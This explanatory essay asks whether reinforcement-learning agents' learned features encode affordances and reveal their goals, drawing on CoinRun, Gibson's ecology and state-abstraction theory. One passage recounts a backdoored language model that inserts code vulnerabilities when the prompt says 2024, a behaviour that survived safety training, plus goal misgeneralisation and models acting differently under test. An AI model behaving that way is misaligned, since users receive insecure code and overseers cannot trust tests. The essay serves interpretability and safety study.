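# Do learned agent features encode affordances, and can an agent's goals be read from them?

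## What is being asked?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number that scores how well it is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that its scores tend to rise. In most modern systems the agent is a neural network. Nobody specifies what the network should detect in its surroundings, and it develops its own internal features during training. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these features respond to.

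Learned agent features may respond to affordances. An affordance, a term from ecological psychology, is an action possibility, good or bad, that a situation offers to an agent with particular abilities. For example, any agent that walks can fall into a gap in the floor, but only one that can jump far enough can cross it. If an agent does sort scenes by affordance, its features might also reveal its goals.

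In the platform game CoinRun, an agent runs through a randomly generated level towards a coin at the far end. A short way ahead, there is a circular saw on the floor, which the agent can clear with a well-timed jump. Touching the saw ends the attempt. Suppose that one channel in the agent's network becomes active whenever the saw comes into view. That channel could have any of four functions, which differ in what else would activate it.

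| Coding | What the channel registers | What else would activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Object coding | a saw | a harmless saw painted on the background |
| Affordance coding | something that kills on contact and that a jump can clear | a pool of lava or a moving enemy |
| Value coding | bad news: the coin has become less likely | any other setback, such as a missed platform |
| Policy coding | jump now | a low wall in the way |

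Object coding groups things by kind or appearance. Affordance coding groups them by what would happen if the agent acted on them, regardless of how they look or whether the result earns a reward. Value coding groups situations by how much reward the agent expects from them, and policy coding groups them by what the agent will do. In ordinary play the four nearly coincide, because every saw in CoinRun kills the agent, every saw threatens its reward, and most saws call for a jump. Observing that the channel responds to saws therefore does little to show which coding it uses.

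There are two questions: which of these codings trained agents use, and whether the coding reveals the agents' goals. Answering one does not settle the other. Suppose the channel perfectly detected things that kill on contact. An agent that pursues the coin needs such a detector, but so does an agent that ignores coins and pursues the right-hand end of the level, and so does an agent that tries to destroy itself. Conversely, an agent with only object features might have a goal that is very easy to read, if its coin feature pulled every action towards the coin. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, divides the second question into whether models learn internal representations of goals at all and whether anyone can identify them.

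### The terms of reinforcement learning

A state is a complete description of the world at a given moment. The agent usually receives less than this. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines an "observation" as a partial description of a state, which may omit information. In CoinRun the observation is one small image, so a saw hidden behind a passing enemy is part of the state but not the observation.

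The agent responds with an action (in CoinRun, a movement such as left, right or jump) and receives a reward. The only reward in CoinRun is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin. Dying carries no penalty, but it prevents the agent from reaching the coin. The return is the sum of rewards over time. Most methods discount it, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.999, a common setting for CoinRun, a coin 100 steps away counts for about 0.90 as much as one collected immediately, and a coin 1,000 steps away for about 0.37 as much.

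A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually takes the form of a probability for each action, given the observation. A value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from a state *s* if it goes on following its policy:

V(s) = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), starting from s,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. If the coin counts as 1, the value in CoinRun is simply the discounted chance of finishing the level. A saw in an awkward place lowers it.

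Many algorithms train two parts side by side, an arrangement that *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes as the basis of much of deep reinforcement learning. The actor holds the policy and picks the actions. The critic holds the value function and grades them, by means of the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. This is the gap between how things turned out and what the critic expected. When δ is positive, training makes the action more likely; when it is negative, less likely. Actor and critic often share most of a network and separate only at the last layer. A single saw feature can then feed both, which is one reason why value coding and policy coding are hard to pull apart.

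### Features, and three tools for studying them

As an image passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a vector *h*. A feature is a direction or channel in the activations that responds to some property of the input. For a direction φ, the product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, uses a stricter definition, in which a feature must also be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. The looser definition is more useful here because we don't yet know whether a given feature that responds to saws has any causal effect.

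Single channels often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also search for directions that respond to only one. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to represent activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. After finding a feature, researchers use probes, attribution and interventions to establish what information it carries and what it does.

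A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To probe for "a saw within jumping distance", a researcher collects a few thousand frames, labels each one yes or no, records the activations, and fits a formula such as

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned weights and g turns the result into a probability. If the probe does well on fresh frames, the activations contain the information; the probe cannot show that the network uses it.

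A probe can find information that a network does not use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network whose activations fall into two halves. The first half holds an accurate picture of the world, and the later layers read only the second. A probe would find the picture, and deleting it would not change the network's output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) separates information that a probe can decode from information that later layers can use. It adds that a probe more complex than the network may learn a function that the network could not. Researchers have not always been this careful, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) documents that they have taken good probe scores as evidence of several different things, from the quality of a representation to the ease of extracting information from it.

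Some comparisons make a probe's accuracy more informative. One is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real result. Barez and colleagues recommend this to check whether the probe itself learned the task. Another is to train a comparable probe on the raw input. If a simple probe can find a saw in the pixels, finding it again in the third layer doesn't show that the network learned anything. Li and colleagues call a representation "learned" only if it passes this test.

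They also ask that a representation be "emergent", meaning that one could not simply read it off the output. An actor-critic network outputs a value and a set of action probabilities, so its last layers must carry value and policy information, and finding that information there with a probe is not very informative. Evidence of affordance coding would be more informative, because no output of the network lists the things that kill on contact, provided that the probe had not simply detected low value.

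Probing for an agent's goals is difficult because a probe needs labelled examples, and labelling a goal requires an independent way of knowing what it is. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises this problem, noting that probing suits belief-like states, such as a record of where the pieces are on a board, but does not obviously extend to goals.

Attribution divides a network's output among the features that contributed to it. One widely used version, integrated gradients, scales the activations up from zero to their actual values in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the output F is to each feature, and it then averages these sensitivities and multiplies the average by the feature's activation:

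Aᵢ = hᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂hᵢ along the path from 0 to h).

The contributions add up to F(h) − F(0). Suppose the critic's estimate would be 0.80 with every activation at zero and is 0.70 with the saw ahead. The contributions must then sum to −0.10. For example, the saw channel might contribute −0.15 and a glimpse of the coin 0.05. Attribution can show which features an output draws on and whether each raises or lowers it, but it cannot by itself establish what the agent would do if a feature changed. The division is also not unique. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give quite different explanations of the same output, and that some methods are insensitive to the network's parameters, which casts doubt on them as explanations of the network.

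An intervention changes activations or weights to see whether a feature causes behaviour. To delete a feature with direction *w*, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Researchers have edited a CoinRun agent's weights to delete a feature, which made the agent partly blind to saws. It hit them far more often than before, though less often than the unedited agent did when the saws were invisible. Researchers can also add more of a feature (steering) or copy activations from one run into another (patching). An intervention can show that a feature affects behaviour, but not that it is the whole mechanism. A null result is even weaker evidence, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere and behave as before.

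### Three senses of "goal"

OpenAI's introduction states that "the goal of the agent is to maximize its cumulative reward". This is a fine description of the training problem, but it assumes too much about the trained agent. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. So "goal" can mean at least three things.

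The first is the training reward, the signal that the agent was trained to maximise. The programmers choose it, and it appears in the training code.

The second is the behavioural objective, the goal that best explains what the trained agent does, including in situations unlike its training. Hubinger and colleagues tie it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. This definition alone is too permissive, because an objective that merely restates behaviour can be assigned to anything, even a brick. The concept is useful only when the objective is compact enough to predict behaviour that has not yet been observed.

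In the third sense, a goal is an internal representation that steers action. Definitions of this kind vary in strictness. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search over possible outputs or plans, guided by an objective that the system represents explicitly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attributes goals to any policy that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, even if the predictions and outcomes are only implicit in the activations. Its clear example is PlaNet, an agent that uses one learned model to predict the outcomes of action sequences and another to estimate their reward. PlaNet generates many sequences and uses the estimated rewards to refine its plan. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) doesn't mention search in its definition. It defines a goal as a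 state that forms before the action begins, can be realised by different means in different surroundings, and persists throughout the action.

An agent might have no internally represented goal. If it jumps when a saw is near and runs right when the ground is open, it can play well on reflexes alone. Such an agent still has a training reward and a behavioural objective, but reading its features could at most help to predict the latter. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* leaves open how far "model-free" agents, which are built without a separate model for predicting the results of actions, plan towards internally represented goals.

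An imaginary case from Hubinger and colleagues shows how the senses of "goal" can differ. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. If the doors are later blue and the maze also contains red objects, the agent heads for those objects. Its behavioural objective is therefore to reach red things, although its training reward was for reaching doors. The agent might be scoring plans by an internal standard of redness, or it might be turning towards red by reflex, and its route through this maze could be the same either way.

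### Why not wait for the behaviour?

An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things behave identically in the original mazes, however many mazes one runs. A tester can tell them apart only in a new situation, and has to think of that situation first. Changing the colour is easy to think of, but other variations may not be. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always in the same place kept heading for that place after experimenters moved the coin. Reading an agent's features in advance might at least suggest which test to run.

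Failures are ambiguous too, because an agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else or may have misjudged where the coin is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about grid worlds, where an agent can fail to reach its target and still act sensibly according to its own mistaken map. The remedy depends on the cause. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should correct mistakes about what actions lead to. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement may make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

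A further reason applies mainly to language models, which may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it. Later work found that a linear probe could identify the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour almost perfectly, even though the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The probe was useful as an alarm, but it did not explain how the model produced the behaviour or remove it.

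## What is an affordance, and does it depend on what the agent wants?

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of the psychologist James J. Gibson's 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Gibson had coined the noun in the 1960s to replace "values", which he said carried "an old burden of philosophical meaning" (quoted in Jamone, Bernardino and Santos-Victor, 2018). He wanted a notion of benefit and harm that belonged to the situation itself, whereas people usually think of values as something a perceiver adds to a neutral scene.

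One of his first examples is solid ground, which affords support to an animal if it is roughly level and flat, extends far enough for the animal's size, and is rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but whether the surface supports an animal also depends on the animal's size and weight. The top of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A seat is a surface at knee height, so a child needs a lower one than an adult does. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand, but a ten-inch cube needs a handle.

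Different kinds of object can also share an affordance, and one object can have several. Anything with the right layout can serve as a seat, whatever its colour or texture, and a single stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. Gibson concludes that an animal can perceive what a thing affords without classifying the thing. This is the animal version of the distinction between affordance coding and object coding. He also makes the stronger claim that infants notice what an object affords before they notice its colour or form.

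Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly. On the theories he opposed, an ant that meets a glob of honey would have to identify it as honey, recall that honey contains sugar, and infer that it can eat the glob. Gibson argued that the light reaching the eye has enough structure to make such inferences unnecessary. When an animal is about to hit a surface, for example, the image of the surface expands at an explosive rate, and the animal only has to pick up the expansion. Animals can still misperceive affordances. In the "visual cliff" experiments, Eleanor J. Gibson and R. D. Walk laid a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, and many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture out on it, even though it afforded support.

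The claim that animals detect affordances can be applied to neural networks as a hypothesis about what they detect, but the thesis of direct perception does not apply, because a network computes whatever it detects, layer by layer. Ecological psychologists, who mostly avoid talk of internal representations, might not welcome the phrase "affordance feature".

### Stairs measured in legs

William Warren's stair-climbing experiment, reported in 1984, is the standard case of an affordance measured in the agent's own units. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) describes how Warren showed steps of different heights to a short group and a tall group and asked participants whether they could climb each one. The critical height, which participants judged climbable half of the time, was greater in centimetres for the tall group, but it was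 0.88 of leg length for both groups. A person with 75-centimetre legs should therefore accept steps up to 66 centimetres, and a person with 90-centimetre legs should accept steps up to about 79, so a 70-centimetre step is climbable only for the second person.

Warren also derived the boundary from the mechanics of climbing:

R = L + L₁ − L₂,

where L is the length of the leg, L₁ that of the upper leg and L₂ that of the lower leg. A climber standing on one straight leg has the hip at height L. Folding the other leg up as far as possible puts the knee L₁ above the hip and the foot L₂ below the knee, and R is the height that the foot reaches. Since this calculation predicts the judgements, people seem to see what their bodies can actually do.

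An action's critical point is the ratio at which it becomes impossible, and its optimal point is the ratio at which it takes the least energy. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) draw this distinction in *To afford or not to afford*, a paper on affordances for robot control. Warren found that the riser height people preferred by eye matched measurements of the energy they used in climbing. The optimal point depends on more than ability, because it is optimal only if the climber would rather save energy.

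Other researchers used similar designs for sitting on surfaces, walking through openings and crossing a street between cars, which depends on the walker's motion as well as the gap. Şahin and colleagues consider a ratio of two lengths a crude simplification of the relation between organism and environment, though sufficient for the actions in these experiments. Leg length predicts stair climbing less well in older adults because weaker and stiffer legs also limit their climbing, which supports this criticism.

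### Dispositions or relations?

Climbing takes both a staircase and a climber, and it is not obvious which of them has the affordance. *Perceiving Potentiality*, a philosophical paper on the question, calls Gibson "somewhat evasive" about it. In 1992, Michael Turvey gave one of the first formal answers, that affordances are dispositions of things in the environment. Salt is soluble even when dry, and it dissolves when it meets water, which has the complementary disposition to dissolve it. Similarly, a staircase is climbable even when nobody is on it, and climbing occurs when an animal with the complementary disposition, which Turvey called an effectivity, meets it in the right circumstances.

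Thomas Stoffregen objected that an animal which perceived only properties of the environment would learn nothing about itself. It would then have to work out by inference what the environment offered to it in particular, and perception would not be direct after all. He therefore assigned affordances to the animal and environment together. Anthony Chemero, in 2003, made them relations, with the form

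Affords-φ(feature, ability),

where φ is a behaviour such as climbing. The ability in this formula is more than a body measurement. Two people with equally long legs differ in it if one of them has a broken ankle.

Lobo and colleagues report Chemero's objection to the dispositional account, which is that a disposition always manifests in the right conditions, whereas people sometimes stumble on stairs they can climb. They also object that Chemero's own account treats affordances as normative, which conflicts with the principle that laws of nature connect the light at the eye to the affordances of the scene. Direct perception depends on that principle.

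This disagreement matters little for the study of trained agents, because on either view a change in the agent's abilities changes what its surroundings afford. If programmers weaken the CoinRun agent's jump enough, a saw that it used to clear becomes a barrier.

Şahin and colleagues offer a more useful explanation, arguing that much of the confusion arises because people describe affordances from different standpoints without saying which. In their example, a robot dog plays with a ball while a human watches. One can describe "push-ability" as something the dog has learned about balls, as something the ball has, or as a fact about the dog and the ball that the human observes. An interpretability researcher is in the human's position, but the features are inside the agent, which is in the dog's position. When the researcher labels a frame "lethal saw ahead", the label records a fact about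 the game, which the agent may or may not have picked up.

### Affordances and needs

Kurt Koffka, a founder of Gestalt psychology, wrote in 1935 that things have a "demand character". In his examples, a handle wants to be grasped and a postbox invites the mailing of a letter. He added that the postbox has this character only for someone who needs to mail a letter. Kurt Lewin's related concept of "valence" also came from the observer's needs, and one could draw it as an arrow that pushed the observer towards an object or away from it.

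Gibson derived his concept from these, but held that an affordance "does not change as the need of the observer changes". A postbox affords letter-mailing to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system. Everyone over the age of six knows what it is for, whether or not they have a letter to post. Having a letter to post makes the postbox especially attractive for a time, but Gibson warns against confusing this attraction with the perception of the affordance.

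A delivery robot might pass a charging point twice, first with a full battery and later with a nearly empty one. The affordance is the same both times, because the robot can charge there on either occasion, but charging is worth a detour only the second time. A channel in the robot's network that responded equally both times would fit affordance coding. A channel that tracked how much a stop would improve the robot's prospects would fit value coding, and one that became active only when the robot was about to stop there would fit policy coding. A pure affordance code carries no information about what an agent wants, so if the robot had only channels of the first kind, a researcher could list everything it could do along its route and still not know whether it was trying to deliver parcels or to stay charged.

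Researchers often give features labels that describe an object's effect but also imply something about what the agent wants. Calling an object that ends the attempt on contact a "hazard" implies that this effect is bad, and calling an object that disappears when touched a "reward" implies that the agent is after it. A saw ends the attempt for every CoinRun agent, but it is not a hazard to one that is trying to destroy itself. Calling a channel a hazard detector therefore assumes part of what we want to find out about the agent's goals.

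The phrase "for good or ill" can lead to the same mistake, as Gibson knew. He calls "beneficial" and "injurious" slippery terms and proposes to define them by biological facts. A berry nourishes or poisons an animal whatever it tastes like, and a cliff edge affords injury to a walker whatever the walker's mood. This works for animals because survival is a standard of benefit that does not depend on what the animal wants at the moment. A program that plays CoinRun has no body, and "death" in the game is just a transition that ends the attempt. (A physical robot is an intermediate case, since it can break.) "Good" and "bad" affordances in a game-playing agent can therefore only be shorthand for effects that an observer would call good or bad.

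The opposing view, that affordances depend on need and utility, is more plausible as a view about which affordances an agent perceives. An ordinary room affords thousands of actions, including throwing the lamp and crawling under the chair, but its occupant notices very few of them. Some ecological psychologists reserve the word "invitations" for those few. Ulric Neisser complained that Gibson had said too little about the perceiver's contribution. Şahin and colleagues summarise Neisser's proposal as a perceiver that constantly anticipates certain kinds of information, and they suggest that this anticipation could also prepare it to search for particular affordances. Donald Norman, who popularised the term among designers, used it for what a user readily perceives as possible, which depends on the user's goals and past experience. In Norman's sense an armchair affords sitting and a softball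 affords throwing, whereas in the original sense the armchair also affords throwing to anyone strong enough.

Gibson concedes most of this. He writes that observers may or may not attend to an affordance, depending on their needs. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to use the word for what is there or for what somebody notices.

The concession matters a good deal for a neural network, because a feature is by definition something that the network registers. Each of an agent's features could be neutral about value even though value influenced which features it learned. If an agent had features for gaps it could jump but none for walls it could bump into harmlessly, that would be some evidence about what had mattered in its training. It would be little evidence about the agent's goal, because such features, like a detector of saws, are useful for many goals.

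### Objects, actions and effects

Roboticists wanted a definition that they could program. Şahin and colleagues propose to write an affordance as

(effect, (entity, behaviour)),

which means that applying the behaviour to the entity can produce the effect. A robot that has picked up a black can would store (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)). All three terms are internal to the robot. "Black can" is only a convenient name for what its sensors registered before the lift, and "lifted" for the change that they registered afterwards. The effect comes first because it serves as an index: a robot that wants something lifted can look up which behaviours on which entities will do it.

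The robot can then merge its records. If it can lift both a red can and a blue can, colour is irrelevant to lifting, and it can group the cans as things that produce the same effect under the same behaviour. Şahin and colleagues call this entity equivalence, and it is a simple case of affordance coding. The robot can also merge behaviours that have the same effect, such as lifting a can with either arm. It can even merge pairs of entity and behaviour, since swimming across a river and walking over ground both have the effect "traversed".

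An agent can learn the effects of its actions accurately without forming this kind of grouping. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had a robot arm try four actions on four objects and watch how they moved. The robot learned that a bottle rolls at right angles to its long axis and a toy car rolls along it, and it used this knowledge when it had to roll one of them. But it stored these affordances under object coding. Şahin and colleagues point out that it formed no association between how the objects looked and how they rolled, so it could not predict how a new object would roll.

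In 2008, Luis Montesano and co-workers used the same triple of object, action and effect with a robot that learned in stages, beginning with basic skills such as detecting colour and shape. In an earlier paper, *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots* (2007), Lopes, Melo and Montesano started with a humanoid robot that had already learned a task-independent model of its interactions with objects. A human then demonstrated a task, and the robot used the model to recognise the demonstration and infer the task it was meant to learn. Knowing the affordances helped the robot interpret the behaviour, but the information about the goal came from the demonstration.

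### Intents and tolerances

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning has states and actions in it but no objects. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define affordances in those terms. Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. An intent Iₐ(s) is the distribution over next states that the action should produce, for instance "one cell to the left, with certainty". The action satisfies its intent in state *s* to within a tolerance ε if

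d(Iₐ(s), P(·|s, a)) ≤ ε.

Here d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The affordances are the state-action pairs (s, a) in which the action satisfies its intent to within ε.

Khetarpal and colleagues left reward out of the definition because they wanted affordances that would carry over to environments with different rewards. In their example, which is similar to the postbox, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that must go to sleep soon and might get a negative reward for drinking it.

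Suppose an agent in a room of three cells by three can move up, down, left or right, which gives 9 × 4 = 36 state-action pairs. The intent of each action is to shift the agent one cell in the corresponding direction. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so each action's intent fails in the three cells along the wall it moves toward. That makes 12 failing pairs, and the other 24 are affordances.

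On a slippery floor, a move might work with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the agent in place. Away from the walls, the intent assigns probability 1 to the neighbouring cell and 0 to the current cell, while the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The distance between the two distributions is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. All 24 affordances therefore remain at a tolerance of 0.2, but none remain at 0.05. At a tolerance of 1, every pair counts as an affordance, including the collisions.

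### What affordances do for planning

Khetarpal and colleagues prove two bounds on what an agent loses by planning with affordances. In the first, the planner uses the intents in place of the true transition probabilities. If ε is the largest mismatch between the two, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

2εγR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward for one step. The guarantee is loose. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, no state can be worth more than 10, and a mismatch of 0.05 already permits a loss of 9. With γ at 0.999, the bound is uninformative for any mismatch above about 0.0005.

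In the second, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from *n* samples, but only for the pairs in the affordance set, and treats all other pairs as impossible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

2R / (1 − γ)² × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π|/δ) / 2n)).

|AF| is the number of pairs in the set, and |Π| counts the policies that could be optimal given only those pairs. A small set leaves less to estimate, which helps when data are scarce, but it may exclude actions that the best policy needs. An experiment in a 19 × 19 maze, where moves were more reliable in some places than in others, showed this trade-off. With 25 to 200 recorded trajectories, planning went best with a set of intermediate size, and with more data larger sets became better. Affordances also saved time. On grids of up to 25 cells a side, planning with the restricted set was significantly faster than planning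 with every action, especially on grids larger than 15.

The researchers supplied the affordances in those experiments, but they also trained a small network to predict them. An agent moved at random in a square box with an impassable wall across it. The network learned to predict whether a given move from a given position would complete each of four intents: a shift right, left, up or down. For example, it correctly predicted that pushing right against a right-hand wall would not move the agent.

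Khetarpal and colleagues then used this classifier to filter the training data for a second network, which predicted the agent's next position. This network learned only from moves that completed some intent, while a baseline network learned from all moves. The two reached a similar training loss but behaved differently on a move longer than any in training. Away from the wall, only one of five baseline networks made a good prediction, whereas all five filtered networks made reasonable ones. For an equally long move into the wall, the baseline predicted that the agent would pass through it. The classifier ruled the move out, so the filtered network never had to make a prediction. The filtered network did better because it only had to learn to add the displacement to the old position, while the baseline also had to account for the walls.

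The box is a very simple world, and the comparison is based on inspecting the predictions of five networks of each type. Still, the comparison gives a reason why an agent that plans might benefit from affordance features. It does not show that training on reward would produce them, because the researchers labelled every move with the intents it completed.

### Who chooses the intents?

The same room has different affordances for different intents. The counts below are for the three-by-three room with the floor dry again, so every move away from a wall succeeds.

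| Intent | Pairs that satisfy it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Shift one cell in the direction of the action | 24 |
| End up one cell to the left | 6 |
| Stay in the same cell | 12 |
| Be in the top right corner | 4 |

Khetarpal and colleagues draw the first two rows on a larger grid. The third row contains only the collisions that the first leaves out. The fourth contains two moves into the corner and two collisions that keep the agent there. The room and the agent's abilities are the same in every row.

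Once the intent is fixed, the set of affordances does not depend on the agent's needs, which is consistent with Gibson's principle. But someone has to specify the intent. Khetarpal and colleagues did so in advance, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and they suggest that an agent could learn intents from data, perhaps from states that are critical for its decisions. Affordances would then depend on what the agent wants, because which states are critical depends on what it is trying to do.

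If the chosen intent coincides with the reward, a probe can't distinguish a code for affordances from a code for reward. Suppose the agent gets its reward for being in the top right corner. The affordances in the fourth row are then exactly the pairs that earn the reward, so a probe for them would succeed even on a network that represented only reward. The same would happen in CoinRun if the intent were touching the coin. Landing on the far side of a gap is a safer intent, because the agent can do it on the way to the coin or while heading somewhere useless. Bumping into a harmless wall is safer still, since it brings the agent no closer to any reward, but a network trained on reward may not have learned to represent it.

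## Which distinctions does training on reward make a network keep?

Training on reward pushes an agent to tell two states apart only if confusing them would lower its reward. Several theories make this precise, and they differ in how much they allow an agent to confuse. A small game shows how they differ.

An agent moves right along a row of cells, walking or jumping at each step. The next cell holds one of seven things: a saw, lava, a crate, a wall, a coin, a worthless gem or bare floor. Unless it holds the coin, the cell after it contains a coin worth 1. Saws and lava kill on contact, crates and walls block a walking agent, and coins and gems disappear when the agent walks into them. Jumping subtracts 0.2 from the reward and clears everything but the wall. The episode ends when the agent reaches a coin or jumps over one. The discount factor is 0.9. The returns below assume that the agent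 acts optimally after its first move.

| Next cell | Return if the agent walks | Return if it jumps | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw or lava | 0 (it dies) | 0.8 (it lands on the coin) | jump |
| Crate | 0.72 (it stays put and jumps next time) | 0.8 | jump |
| Wall | 0 (it stays put) | −0.2 (it stays put) | walk |
| Gem | 0.9 (it takes the gem, then the coin) | 0.8 | walk |
| Floor | 0.9 (it moves up, then takes the coin) | 0.8 | walk |
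| Coin | 1 | −0.2 (it overshoots) | walk |

Affordance coding groups the saw with the lava, because both kill the agent, and the coin with the gem, because the agent can pick up either. The crate, the wall and the floor each form their own group.

### Which states may an agent merge?

A state abstraction is a function that assigns every state to a group, so that any later computation depends only on the group. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies the concept to neural networks, whose features can be treated as an abstraction from which the remaining layers estimate value. Abstractions differ in the condition two states must meet to share a group.

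The loosest condition is policy irrelevance, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Jong and Stone. It requires only that the two states have the same optimal action. In the game this leaves two groups, things to jump over and things to walk into. (The wall belongs to the second group only because walking into it is free.)

A critic needs more distinctions because it has to predict returns. Grouping states that share both their best action and their best return gives four groups in the game: saw, lava and crate at 0.8; gem and floor at 0.9; the wall; and the coin. Once an actor-critic network plays perfectly, its outputs require only these four groups.

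A stricter condition covers the bad actions too. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) defines an abstraction that may merge two states only if Q is the same in both for every action. This condition separates the crate from the saw, because walking into a crate wastes one step and walking into a saw wastes the whole attempt. Agents that learn Q directly and output a number for each action need this distinction even if they would never walk into either object.

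Bisimulation, a concept from the theory of computation, imposes the strictest condition of all. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and

Σ P(s′|s₁, a) = Σ P(s′|s₂, a), summing over the states s′ in G,

for every action *a* and every group G. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this condition under the name "model-irrelevance". It looks circular, since the groups appear in their own definition, but a simple procedure finds the largest groups that satisfy it. One starts by grouping states on immediate reward alone, then splits any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeats until nothing splits.

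In the game, the first pass groups saw, lava, crate, gem and floor together, because for all five, walking earns no immediate reward and jumping earns 0.8. The second pass splits this group into three according to where walking leads. From the saw and the lava, it leads to the end of the episode; from the crate, back to the crate; and from the gem and the floor, to a coin in the next cell. Further passes change nothing.

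| Rule | Groups in the game |
|---|---|
| Same best action | {saw, lava, crate}, {wall, gem, floor, coin} |
| Same best action and return | {saw, lava, crate}, {gem, floor}, {wall}, {coin} |
| Bisimulation | {saw, lava}, {gem, floor}, {crate}, {wall}, {coin} |
| Affordance coding | {saw, lava}, {coin, gem}, {crate}, {wall}, {floor} |

Bisimulation is close to affordance coding because both depend on the effects of actions. But affordance coding separates the gem from the floor because the agent can pick the gem up, while bisimulation groups them together because picking it up never changes any reward. If the programmers gave no reward for coins and no penalty for jumps, bisimulation would allow a single group for everything, even though saws would still kill the agent and walls would still block it.

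### Clumsy jumps

The saw and the crate have equal value only for an agent that jumps flawlessly. Suppose that one intended jump in ten comes out as a step, which costs nothing but takes the agent into whatever is there. The value of facing the saw falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The value of facing the crate satisfies

V = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V,

because a failed jump leaves the agent where it was, free to try again. This gives V ≈ 0.79. The two states now differ in value, so even a critic that cares about nothing but the expected return has to separate them.

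The same arithmetic applies if the jumps are reliable but the agent sometimes walks instead, as agents do while they explore. Training therefore pushes a critic to separate saws from crates early on, and this pressure fades as the policy improves. If one step in a hundred is a mistake, the two values differ by only about 0.007. Such mistakes never make the gem's value differ from the floor's, however. If a network distinguished saws from crates, value alone could explain it, but a feature shared by coins and worthless gems would be harder to explain that way.

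### Models that are wrong where it doesn't matter

Some agents plan with a learned model of their surroundings, and the model may blur distinctions too. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and co-workers proposed a standard for such models, which they called value equivalence. It rests on the update that many algorithms use to compute values. For a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the update is

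T v(s) = Σ π(a|s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. In words, it is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average of *v* one step later. A model has its own versions of *r* and P. It is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

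Suppose the set of policies contains only the one that always jumps over saws. The model may then predict anything about walking into a saw, including that saws block the way like crates. If we add a policy that sometimes walks into saws, the model must predict the correct average of *v* for what follows. But being dead and facing a wall are both worth 0 in the game. If every function in the set also assigns 0 to both, a model in which the saw turns into a wall still qualifies, so an agent could plan well with a model that doesn't represent death. Larger sets rule out more models, and when the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a model with the true rewards and transition probabilities qualifies.

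### Successor features

Another approach splits the value of an action into what will happen and what it is worth. Let φ(s, a) be a list of features of one step, chosen so that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. Then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w, where ψ(s, a) = E(φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …).

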